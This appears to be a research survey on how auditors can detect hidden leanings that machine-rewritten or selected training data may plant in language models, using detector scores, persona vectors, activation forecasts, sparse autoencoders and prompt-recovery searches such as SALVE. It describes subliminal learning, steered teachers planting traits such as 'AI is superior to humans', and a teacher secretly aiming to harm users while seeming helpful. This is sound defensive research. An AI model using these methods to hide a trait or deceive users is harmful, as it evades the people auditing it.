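Some of these changes come close to being a leaning. The rewrites used "because" and similar words less often, and phrases such as "looking back" more often. A narrator who had been in the middle of a painful event now seemed to have come to terms with it. A student model trained on many such stories might learn that attitude as well as the punctuation, although van Nuenen didn't train one.

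Rewriting also made the stories harder to trace to their originals by style. Matching each rewrite to the original closest in style was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Meaning changed much less than style, so an auditor who receives originals and rewrites in separate, unlabelled sets would do better to match them by meaning.

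No single style change reliably indicates rewriting by every model. The rewrites that van Nuenen studied had a smaller share of function words ("the", "of", "and"), but Shan and colleagues found that editing by their three open models strongly increased that share. The two studies used different texts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the disagreement. The 14 style measures that Shan and colleagues used separated edited from human text with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for EditLens.

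Style also changes for reasons unrelated to language models. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess authors' native language from the abstracts of research papers. One classifier's accuracy fell from 72.8% for papers published up to 2015 to 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and they suggest that better machine translation was responsible. Rewriting the abstracts with recent language models reduced accuracy by more than this decline. Rewriting therefore removes traces of the author, but someone who uses old text as a reference corpus could mistakenly attribute earlier changes to rewriting.

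### Why a positive result says little about a leaning

Even a perfect detector of machine-edited text can only narrow the search for a leaning. If 3,000 documents in a corpus of 10,000 are machine rewrites, and 300 of those rewrites are slanted, keeping only the rewrites raises the share of slanted documents from 3% to 10%. The detector can't separate the 300 slanted rewrites from the other 2,700.

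A slant could make a text look less like a model's work. Desai and colleagues found that the models they tested treated hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, and Belem and colleagues found that the rewriters they studied tended to remove hedges. Changing "may cause" to "causes" might therefore make a text look slightly more human, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Copy editing alone can change a detector's score. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 AI-text detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional human editing. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. If two sets of documents get different detector scores, the cause may be a difference in how well they were edited.

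### Pooling the scores

When a leaning is too weak to show in any one document's score, the auditor can average the scores across documents, as in the earlier sample-size calculations. Studies that measure AI text commonly do something similar. Relevant Audience, a marketing site, reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship or editing on about 10% of English web pages in July 2026, and that Pew said its method cannot label any single page.

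The simplest pooled result is the share of documents flagged, $f$. If the test's true positive rate is $t$ and its false positive rate is $u$, both measured on similar text, the share of slanted documents is about

$$\frac{f-u}{t-u}.$$

For a test with $t=0.91$ and $u=0.05$ that flags 11% of a corpus, this gives 7%.

Counting flags wastes information when a leaning moves every document slightly. Suppose a judge scores each document from 0 to 1 for how certain it sounds. Clean documents average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a slanted rewriter raises the average to 0.52, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with that spread. With a threshold of 0.80, the judge would flag about 13 clean documents in 10,000 and 26 slanted ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 21,000 documents in each group. Comparing the average scores takes about 390 in each group, by the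 formula used earlier to plan an audit. Auditors should keep the raw scores as well as the flags.

Grouping documents by who rewrote them can help just as much. If five rewriters each supplied a fifth of a corpus and only one of them shifts its text by 0.2 standard deviations, the corpus average shifts by only 0.04. Detecting that shift takes about 9,800 documents from the corpus and the same number from a reference corpus. Testing each rewriter separately takes about 580 documents per rewriter, or 2,900 in total, even after correcting for running five tests.

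Suppliers don't always say which model rewrote a document, and detectors can't always identify it. The best detectors that Desai and colleagues tested named the right company for at least 97% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for at most 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. These detectors attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. The texts were written from scratch, so the figures for rewrites could be lower.

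Rewriters that handled different subjects will have different average scores regardless of their leanings, so here too the auditor should compare each rewrite's score with the score of the original document.

There is little direct evidence on how well pooling by rewriter works for leanings. In the closest result, Chen and colleagues found that a model removed problematic examples more accurately when it also received signals from their forecaster, which had examined the whole dataset.

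Averaging scores can't reveal a leaning that doesn't affect them at all. In a corpus with too many accurate reports of delayed flights, a judge that is asked whether each report is fair to airlines would answer yes every time, and the average would show nothing wrong. The auditor needs plainer questions, such as whether the report is about planes or trains and whether the news is good or bad, so that the leaning appears in the totals.

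### An invented example

The two paragraphs below and all the scores are invented. The auditor suspects that a rewriter trusts officials more than other people. The original comes from a local blog:

> The council says the new bus lane might cut journey times by about five minutes, though it's only been running for three weeks. I've timed my own trip and can't see much difference yet. Some of the shopkeepers on Mill Road reckon they've lost customers because nobody can park.

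The rewriter's version is:

The council reports that the new bus lane cuts journey times by about five minutes, although it has been operating for only three weeks. My own trip has not changed noticeably so far. Several shopkeepers on Mill Road, where parking is no longer available, feel they have lost customers.

| Tool | Original | Rewrite | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, with phrases such as "trust the authorities" | 0 matches | 0 matches | Neither text uses a listed phrase |
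| Judge rating each text alone for trust in officials (0–10, threshold 7) | 2 | 3 | Neither text openly sides with the council |
| Classifier trained on articles that defer to officials (threshold 0.60) | 0.07 | 0.10 | Neither text resembles the labelled examples |
| Detector of machine editing (threshold 0.50) | 0.05 | 0.83 | A model probably reworded the second text |
| Count of contractions | 4 | 0 | The second text is more formal |

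None of these results shows that "might cut" became "cuts", or that the shopkeepers' reason for losing customers became a passing remark about parking. A judge comparing the two versions could detect both changes, but it couldn't determine whether the rewriter favours officials, drops hedges regardless of who is speaking, or made an unusual choice in this one paragraph.

To find out, the auditor could collect 2,000 hedged claims by officials and 2,000 by other people, and count how often the rewriter removes the hedge. If it removed the hedge from 14% of the officials' claims and 5% of the others, while a neutral rewriter removed it from 5% of both, that would be good evidence of a leaning towards officials. If the suspect rewriter removed the hedge from 14% of both, the problem would be overconfidence in general.

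## Screening text through a model's internal activations

Judges and classifiers assess a document's text. An auditor who has the base model's weights can also run the document through the model and record its activations. Because this is the model that will be trained, its activations may reveal a leaning that a separate judge misses. Another model may have different activations for the same text.

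### Computing a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to compute a persona vector. Take sycophancy, or insincere flattery. The auditor supplies only the name of the trait and a short description. The software then writes prompts that bring out flattery and prompts that bring out the opposite, and collects the model's answers to both. It averages the activations within each set of answers at one layer (one of the several dozen steps in which the model processes a token), and the vector is the difference:

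$$v=\operatorname{mean}\,a(\text{flattering answers})-\operatorname{mean}\,a(\text{other answers}).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as their subject, but not other differences that accompany the trait. If the flattering answers also contain more exclamation marks, the vector will partly measure exclamation marks. Anthropic checks its vectors by steering the model with them, and adding the sycophancy vector made the model flatter users. This shows that the vector can produce the trait, but a document could still score high for another reason.

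Anthropic studied two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model.

### Comparing a response with the model's own

To score a training response, the auditor averages its activations and takes the dot product with $v$, which gives its projection on the persona vector. The projection alone can mislead, because the model may already answer in that manner. Anthropic therefore uses the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

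$$\mathrm{PD}(x,y)=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the base model's own response to $x$. In an invented example, suppose the training reply to a proud poet has a projection of 1.8 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own reply has 1.7, while for a question about tax the projections are 0.9 and 0.1. The poetry reply is more flattering than the tax reply, but training on it would change little because the model's own reply is almost as flattering. Training on the tax reply should shift the model more.

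Kowal and colleagues also show why the score should be related to training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations describes how the activations would have to change to make the training response more likely, and an example encourages a trait if that change points along $v$. An accurate calculation also has to account for how the weights link one text to another. Kowal and colleagues leave that part out and use the gap between the two responses to approximate the gradient. These are rough approximations, so experiments are needed to test whether the score works.

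Anthropic reports that the method predicted well which traits each of its test datasets would produce. In a harder test, Anthropic fine-tuned models on samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, using those with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, or a random set. The high-scoring samples strengthened the trait compared with the random ones, and the low-scoring samples usually weakened it. This remained true after a language model had removed every sample that openly showed the trait.

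Some of the flagged samples were not obviously problematic to people, and a judge model had not flagged them either. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy. Samples in which a model answered a vague question promoted hallucination, plausibly because a model that doesn't ask what the user meant has to invent the missing details. These comparisons used the extremes of a large collection, so they are weaker evidence about a corpus in which every document scores slightly above normal.

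Kowal and colleagues tested how well such scores pick out the harmful half of a mixed dataset. They removed the highest-scoring examples from each of four datasets (bad medical advice, objectionable opinions, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems) and trained again. The projection methods did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as the medical advice and the opinions did for "evil". On the maths problems, the plain projection sometimes failed entirely, and the projection difference was less reliable than slower methods that compute gradients.

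This is a serious weakness for an audit of hidden leanings. Anthropic found that training on wrong maths answers can make a model more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, even though the wrong answers look no more evil than correct ones. The scores seem to work best on text where a careful reader also has some chance of spotting the problem.

A pre-training document has no request and no answer, so the formula needs adapting. For a corpus of rewrites, the natural substitute for the model's own response is a neutral rewrite of the same source:

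$$s_i=v\cdot\big[a(\text{suspect rewrite}_i)-a(\text{neutral rewrite}_i)\big].$$

When $s_i$ is averaged over many sources, the earlier formula for matched samples gives the number of documents needed, as it does for any other readout. Krishnan's figure for the "paranoid" news rewriter was also an average along one direction. It is not yet known whether $s_i$ would detect a dolphin lover's faithful paraphrases.

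### Adding a dataset's average to the model

Wang and colleagues do without a persona vector. They run the base model on the training examples, take the activations at the last token of each, and average them at every layer $l$. While the model answers a test question, they add this average to its activations:

$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)},\qquad \tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$

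The steering vector comes from the dataset, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the question is "What is your favourite animal?", the share of answers that name the panda is the forecast of how often the model will name it after training. The auditor still has to know which question to ask.

The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target, for the open model Qwen3-14B.

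| Target of the hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close to the actual changes. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small. An auditor who saw forecast rises of 12.4 points for pandas and 12.6 for Reagan would have ranked the two datasets as equally risky, but training raised the preference for pandas by 16.6 points and for Reagan by 89.

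For New York, even the predicted direction was wrong, probably because fine-tuning itself lowers New York's share. Training on an ordinary dataset without the preference cut it to 0.8%, and the share was slightly higher after training on the slanted data than in that control. Adding the average activations may have captured the push towards New York but missed the much larger general effect of training.

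The choice of coefficient also makes the results look better than they should. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the strongest expression of the preference at which the model still wrote coherently. At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, so a method that picks the highest rate in this range can never forecast a fall in the preference. With an average taken from only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at $\alpha=1$, 17.6% at $\alpha=2$ and zero at $\alpha=3$, where the model tends to produce repetitive nonsense. An auditor doesn't know the true answer and would have to fix the coefficient in advance, for instance by using datasets with known effects.

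Wang and colleagues also recorded a forecast change from the starting rate as zero if it was smaller than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. This is why all four forecasts for ordinary data appear as zero. The clean separation between ordinary and slanted data therefore depends partly on their choice of thresholds. To estimate a false positive rate, someone would need to run the method on many ordinary datasets with one threshold fixed in advance.

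The comparison with simpler methods is less impressive because the data had already been screened for the kinds of signs those methods look for. A keyword search and the GPT-4o judge both scored zero on every dataset. Wang and colleagues otherwise gave them a fair chance. The Reagan keywords included words as broad as "freedom", and the judge's instructions explained subliminal learning and mentioned folksy storytelling as a possible sign. A third baseline added a random vector to the activations, and every rate fell below 2%, including New York's. This isn't much of a control, because the random vector probably damaged the model's answers.

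A safety test raises another doubt. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of a set of hostile prompts. Wang and colleagues forecast that training on 100 harmless examples that discussed safety topics would raise this rate to 47.3%, but it rose only to 41.9%. The forecast came from adding the average, yet subtracting it, with $\alpha=-2$, also raised the rate, to 48.0%. Since both changes had a similar effect, the increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything in the data. With 100 examples that avoided safety topics, only adding the average raised the rate, so the method may have detected something real in those examples.

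All the datasets with a hidden preference were slanted throughout. In a mixed corpus where a share $p$ of the documents is slanted, the average becomes

$$\bar h=\bar h_{\text{clean}}+p\,(\bar h_{\text{slanted}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}).$$

At $p=0.01$ the trace is a hundredth as strong. The auditor can't compensate with a larger $\alpha$, because that strengthens the clean part as well and soon makes the output incoherent. The auditor could instead subtract the average of a matched reference corpus, which would remove most of the clean part, and then amplify what is left.

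### Traces that the activations may not show

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried a subtraction of this kind on lists of numbers, using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Teacher models steered towards particular animals wrote the lists, and student models trained on them picked up the preferences. Hadley and Gultepe then compared the untrained base model's average activations on 512 slanted examples and 512 ordinary ones. The difference had no relation to the animal's steering vector, and steering with it did not coherently change the model's preferences.

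Gradients worked better than activations. When Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, each dataset's average pointed slightly towards the vector for the correct animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. Blank and colleagues also report that the gradients on a steered teacher's text have a small but consistent component along the steering direction. A plausible explanation is that activations reflect how the model represents the text, while gradients also reflect which tokens it failed to predict, including the teacher's odd choices.

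The gradients revealed nothing when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt about loving an animal, which is how most experiments on subliminal learning create it. Hadley and Gultepe also doubt that they could have identified the animals if they hadn't already had the right vectors to compare with.

These results are hard to reconcile with the panda forecast, since Wang and colleagues' panda data also consisted of numbers and came from a teacher with a system prompt. They used a larger model, added the average at every layer, and chose the best coefficient afterwards. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and the choice of coefficient is the most worrying. Running both procedures on the same lists, with the coefficient fixed beforehand, would help resolve the disagreement.

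The evidence of a trace is better in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues converted the activations at various points in a document into probabilities for the next word. "New York City" was about equally likely in slanted and ordinary data at the second token, but became more likely in the slanted data further into the document. However, these examples came from Draganov and colleagues, whose filtering left some associations with the trait, so the model may have been picking up faint hints of meaning. That would be useful for an audit, but it isn't the same as detecting a trace in numbers.

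### Listing concepts without naming one first

A persona vector answers a question about one trait. An auditor with no particular suspicion can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$a\approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j,\qquad\text{with most } f_j=0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $f_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or an apology, and a person or a model can label them by reading texts that activate them.

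*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to compare two datasets using sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, the software calculates the share of documents in each dataset where the feature is active, then ranks the features by the difference between the two shares, largest first. In tests on model outputs, this method found bigger differences at a lower cost than two methods that used language models to compare the text.

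Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went further and checked whether such a list predicts what a model learns. They worked with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the model favour the preferred kind. Since one behaviour may be spread over many narrow features, they first grouped features that tend to be active together, and treated each group as a concept. They also grouped examples with similar content. For a group of examples $B_k$ and a concept $m$, they computed

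$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B_k}u_{i,m}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B_k}u_{i,m},$$

where $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the concept appears in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the group matters because preferred responses may be longer everywhere, and longer text activates more features.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and to Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across concepts ($R^2=0.9$). A second version, which looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt each made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect.

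The list also revealed specific problems in Dolci. Some examples reward a model for complying with unsafe requests, and after training, the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. Other groups of examples encouraged flattering answers to speculative physics, a kind of sycophancy for which few auditors would have thought to build a persona vector. Still others encouraged fan fiction with questionable content, or links to help pages on sensitive topics, which were nearly always invented.

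The 90% figure covers only changes that the features represent, because Bhalla and colleagues measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same features. They trained the autoencoder on web text and chat logs, which would teach it common concepts but perhaps not the trace a dolphin-loving paraphraser leaves. Their stability check requires only that an effect have the same sign in both halves of the data, so half of all chance differences would pass. An auditor testing thousands of combinations would still need the Bonferroni correction or something like it.

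Finding and removing the responsible examples doesn't always stop the behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues searched for tell-tale patterns and removed the questionable fan fiction they found, training still increased the behaviour somewhat. They found far more of these stories in the data used for the model's earlier fine-tuning, and suspect that other preference examples reinforced what the model had already learned from that data.

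This method suits rewritten text because each source can supply a pair. The auditor would use the suspect rewrite as the preferred response and a neutral rewrite of the same source as the rejected one. The result would be a list of concepts that the suspect rewriter adds or removes. However, training on single documents differs from training on preferences, so the 90% figure might not apply.

### Cost and the choice of model

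Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The plain projection took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 because the base model has to write its own responses, and the gradient methods took nearly 20 minutes. At those speeds, scoring 500 million documents would take about 7,900 hours of computing by projection, 19,700 by projection difference and over 160,000 with gradients. The real figures could be higher because web pages are often longer than chat responses, though the work can be split across many machines. Someone who only wants an average can score a few thousand documents instead.

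Wang and colleagues' forecast took about 7.5 minutes for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on it. Forecasting therefore saved only about 35 minutes, and training gives the true answer, so an auditor with a small dataset and a small model might as well train. Forecasting makes more sense with a much larger model, or with dozens of candidate datasets to compare. Feature-based screening takes little compute per document, but somebody first has to train an autoencoder for the model in question.

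All of these methods need the model's weights. Chen and colleagues note that they could not compute Wang and colleagues' forecast for the closed models they tested, whereas their own forecaster only needs to read the data and ask the model questions. The closest substitute they could run, the model's rate of bad answers before training, had an AUC of 0.41 when used alone. That result is weak evidence about how well Wang and colleagues' method works, because the substitute ignores the training data. No one seems to have compared reading the data with screening it through activations on the same datasets.

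If the model's weights aren't available, a closely related model may be good enough. Blank and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one tuned for instructions and the other for reasoning, and found that trait vectors helped to predict slanted text in every combination. A model from another family is much less useful for finding the traces that subliminal learning depends on. The choice of model probably matters less when the leaning is visible in the text's content, as with bad medical advice.

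### Traits without a vector

The standard procedure needs a model that can show the trait on request. If the model refuses or isn't capable of the behaviour, the two sets of answers are similar, and subtracting them leaves mostly noise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the procedure yielded no usable vector. In these cases, a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model could work instead. An auditor should confirm by steering that a vector works before treating a low score as evidence that the trait is absent.

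A vector that fails to steer can be informative, because Blank and colleagues' student models never learned the preferences that steering could not produce. Steering easily produced a preference for peacocks, but a student showed none after two passes through the data and acquired it only after ten. A vector that steers successfully may therefore reveal a leaning that a short trial run would miss.

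Even without a vector, the base model's activations can suggest which prompts would get bad answers after training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far the activations for test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. In all twelve settings, prompts that lay further away before training were less likely to get bad answers afterwards. An auditor who suspects a dataset but can't say what is wrong with it could start by testing the prompts whose activations lie closest to that average.

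## Recovering an unnamed leaning from the dataset

An auditor can compute a persona vector only for a trait that somebody has thought of, and few people would think to test soup recipes for a trait as unrelated as a love of trains. When nobody has named the leaning, the auditor can look for the instruction that might have produced the text. If a model wrote the recipes under an instruction to love trains, a copy of that model given the same instruction should predict them slightly better than a copy given any other. The auditor can therefore search for the prompt that makes the dataset most probable under the model.

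### The instruction that fits best

Hu, Koyejo and Potts, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, make this idea precise. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a response and $s^*$ the system prompt that gave the teacher its leaning. For a model with fixed weights, the loss of any candidate prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big].$$

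This is the usual training loss, except that the prompt changes and the weights stay the same. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher's responses are and doesn't depend on $s$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero when $s=s^*$. So no prompt can have a lower loss than the true one. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no other prompt can match its loss, because two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same output probabilities.

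The proof assumes that the auditor has the teacher model, that the data is unlimited, that the teacher sampled each token in proportion to its probability, and that nobody filtered the responses. The experiments didn't meet the last three conditions, so the proof gives a reason to try the search but doesn't guarantee that it will work. The search space is also enormous, with $10^{150}$ possible 30-token prompts for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

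### SALVE

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, SALVE, avoids most of that search by asking the model for suggestions. It has three steps:

1. Software puts 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, where the system prompt would normally go. It trains these vectors to lower the loss on the dataset and leaves the model's weights alone. The vectors don't have to match any real words, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them.
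2. With the soft prompt in place, the software asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model answers in words.
3. Many of these answers are useless, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so the software builds a prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 next sentences for each of four partial prompts, measures the loss of every version on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds it returns the version with the lowest loss.

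For the main test, copies of Qwen2.5-7B with system prompts about loving cats, dogs, eagles or owls each generated 10,000 lists of numbers. Hu and colleagues ran each method five times per animal and measured the loss on lists that the search had not used.

| Prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
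| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

LARGO, an earlier method, also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to put it into words, but it repeats these two steps instead of searching over sentences. GBDA and GCG use gradients to choose the tokens of a prompt directly. Four more methods of that kind also failed to name an animal in any run.

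A low loss isn't enough to produce a readable answer. GBDA's loss was almost as low as LARGO's, but its best prompt for the cat data was gibberish that happened to include "Animals" and "loving". Having the model put a soft prompt into words seems to make the answer readable, though nobody understands well why models can do this.

OPRO works more like a human reader. It shows GPT-5.4-mini some of the data and the scores of earlier guesses, then asks for better prompts. For the cat data, it produced "a strict numeric puzzle solver". But when the teacher's instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern visible in the lists, OPRO recovered that instruction in all five runs.

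These methods can also give a clear but wrong answer. LARGO's best prompt for the owl data described an assistant inspired by "the beauty and elegance of cats". An auditor who didn't know the truth might have reported a love of cats. SALVE takes about an hour and a half on one high-end processor, so it is practical to run it several times and compare the answers.

### Finding a trait that students didn't learn

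Hu and colleagues repeated the test with three more models and also trained students on each dataset. The two Llama students hardly changed their favourite animal, but SALVE still reliably identified the teacher's. Small changes to the training procedure then made the Llama students show the preference too. An auditor who trains one student and sees no effect therefore can't assume that another developer would get the same result. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* instead recovers traits from a student's weight updates, which requires a trained student.

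A recovered prompt describes the writer of a dataset and may reveal little about what training on that dataset will do. It gives the auditor a hypothesis that they still have to check by testing a trained model.

Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on preference data. They took about 740,000 pairs of responses from a public collection and selected the 25,000 that best fitted a prompt about extreme sycophancy, and another 25,000 that best fitted a prompt about an evil AI. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. Claude Sonnet 5 then read each recovered prompt and predicted five ways in which training might change a model, and a judge checked whether any prediction matched the trait. At least one did in 62% of attempts for sycophancy and 74% for the evil AI, but almost never when the prompts were recovered from randomly chosen pairs.

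In one of the random runs, SALVE returned an empty prompt, and Claude still guessed sycophancy in four attempts out of ten. Sycophancy is apparently a natural guess when a model has no information, so guessing it correctly is weaker evidence than correctly guessing something unusual. The runs also varied widely. Five of the 15 prompts recovered from the sycophancy data led to the right guess in at most one attempt in ten, and one of those five contained an instruction to be mean.

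### Recovering a vector

A teacher's leaning may come from steering instead of an instruction, in which case there is no true prompt to find. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, search for the steering vector itself. They first trained a vector that made a model repeat a target, either an animal or a sentence such as "AI is superior to humans". They added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote lists of random numbers. To recover it, they froze a clean copy of the model and trained one new vector $v$ to make those lists as probable as possible. At each layer $\ell$ the activations become

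$$h^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}+\alpha\,g_\ell\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where training also sets the strength $\alpha$ and the range of layers in which the gate $g_\ell$ is close to 1.

To find out what the vector meant, the researchers added it to the model at strengths from 0 to 10 and asked short neutral questions such as "What is this?". The answers are ordinary if the strength is too low and nonsense if it is too high, but in between they tend to be about the leaning. GPT-4o read all the answers and guessed what the vector represented. A judge then scored the guess from 0 to 3, where a score above 2 generally meant that someone could identify the leaning.

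The table gives some of the results for DeepSeek-7B. A similarity of 1 again means that two vectors point in the same direction, and two random vectors of this length would score close to 0.

| Hidden target | Similarity to the original vector | Score of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.86 | 3.0 |
| Owl | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| "AI is superior to humans" | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple" | 0.82 | 3.0 |
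| "You should rob a store" | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end" | 0.48 | 1.5 |

DeepSeek did best with animals, averaging a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama vectors were still close enough for GPT-4o to identify most of the animals. Both measures were near zero on unsteered lists. Some descriptions got only the theme right. With a vector recovered from "I hate immigrants", for instance, Qwen said it hated Chinese people.

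This is remarkably precise for lists of random numbers, but the method assumes that someone created the leaning by adding a single vector at a continuous range of layers. Morgulis and Hewitt report that the method failed in early tests on text from a teacher with a system prompt, and Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a useful steering vector on such text.

SALVE has the opposite weakness. When Hu and colleagues ran it on number lists from steered teachers, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. Even that figure overstates its success, because any mention counted. One success for "dog" was a prompt asking for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play". In another 36 runs, SALVE tested a prompt that named the animal but returned a different one with a lower loss. Reading the rejected prompts might help, but when a search tries hundreds of prompts, some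 will mention a dog by chance, so the auditor would need to run the same search on clean data for comparison.

Morgulis and Hewitt also found that students learned preferences from steered teachers when training changed all of the students' weights. Nief and colleagues had found that this kind of training eliminated the effect, but they used teachers with system prompts. Training all the weights therefore offers less protection than the earlier experiments suggested.

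### How weak correlations add up

Both searches find something in a whole dataset that is invisible in any one document. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general account of how this can happen. They treat the model as a huge table, with a row for every system prompt $s$, a column for every request $p$ with a possible response $r$, and the log-probability of the response in each cell. In tests on real models, about 10,000 dimensions are enough to approximate such tables well. Each system prompt then has a vector $\phi(s)$, each request with its response has a vector $\psi(p,r)$, and

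$$\log P(r\mid s,p)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle.$$

Subtracting the same expression for an empty prompt gives the effect of the instruction:

$$\log P(r\mid s,p)-\log P(r\mid p)\approx\langle v_s,\psi(p,r)\rangle,\qquad v_s=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing).$$

The direction $v_s$ stands for a behaviour, such as loving owls. Almost every training example has a small positive or negative component along it, even an example about tax. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that if training mostly moves the model's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves the vectors $\psi$ roughly unchanged, the default moves in a direction that depends on the sum $\sum_i\psi(p_i,r_i)$. When that sum points along $v_s$, the trained model starts to behave as if it had been given the prompt $s$.

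For example, suppose the components along the owl direction average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. A single example is positive about 51% of the time, so looking at it reveals almost nothing. In 25,000 independent examples, the components add up to about 500, with a standard deviation of only 158.

A dataset can give a model a leaning that none of the dataset's writers had. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected subsets of an ordinary preference dataset by how well they fit an instruction, and models trained on those subsets acquired animal preferences, took on an evil persona or answered in a language that did not occur in the data. The same subsets affected models from different families, although Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, describes the transfer between families as weak. An auditor who traced every document to a harmless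 source could still miss such a leaning, because it comes from how the data were selected.

The account is an approximation, and its assumption about what changes during training is a working hypothesis. It suggests that the effect should be weaker in ordinary fine-tuning data than in preference data because, as Aden-Ali and colleagues point out, ordinary examples are less varied and all of them also push the model towards whatever the dataset openly teaches.

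### Scoring a list of candidate leanings

The difference $\log P(r\mid s,p)-\log P(r\mid p)$ is also a practical score, because it needs no training and only two passes through a model, one with the description $s$ and one without. It is nearly the same as the score Liu and colleagues used to predict students' drift. Ye and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens in the response to reduce the effect of length, then used it to pick examples from an ordinary fine-tuning set for their collection of datasets with side effects.

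Amram used the difference between a model's scores under two descriptions to detect hidden intentions in ordinary prose. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. One version had a system prompt describing an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user but acted helpfully, and another had a prompt describing one that secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. Keyword filters and a judge removed answers that looked unusual. The matching base model, which had no training as an assistant, then scored the remaining answers with a short description of each kind of assistant in its context.

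Two of the answers from the "harm" version scored +0.7 and +1.1, and both read like sensible advice. A score of +0.7 means the answer was about twice as probable under the "harm" description as under the "friend" one, since $e^{0.7}\approx2$. The two scores add up to 1.8, a factor of about 6. Two answers from the "friend" version scored −1.4 and −0.5, which together give a factor of nearly 7 in favour of the "friend" description. These factors shouldn't be taken literally, because Amram found that the scores generally overstate the evidence.

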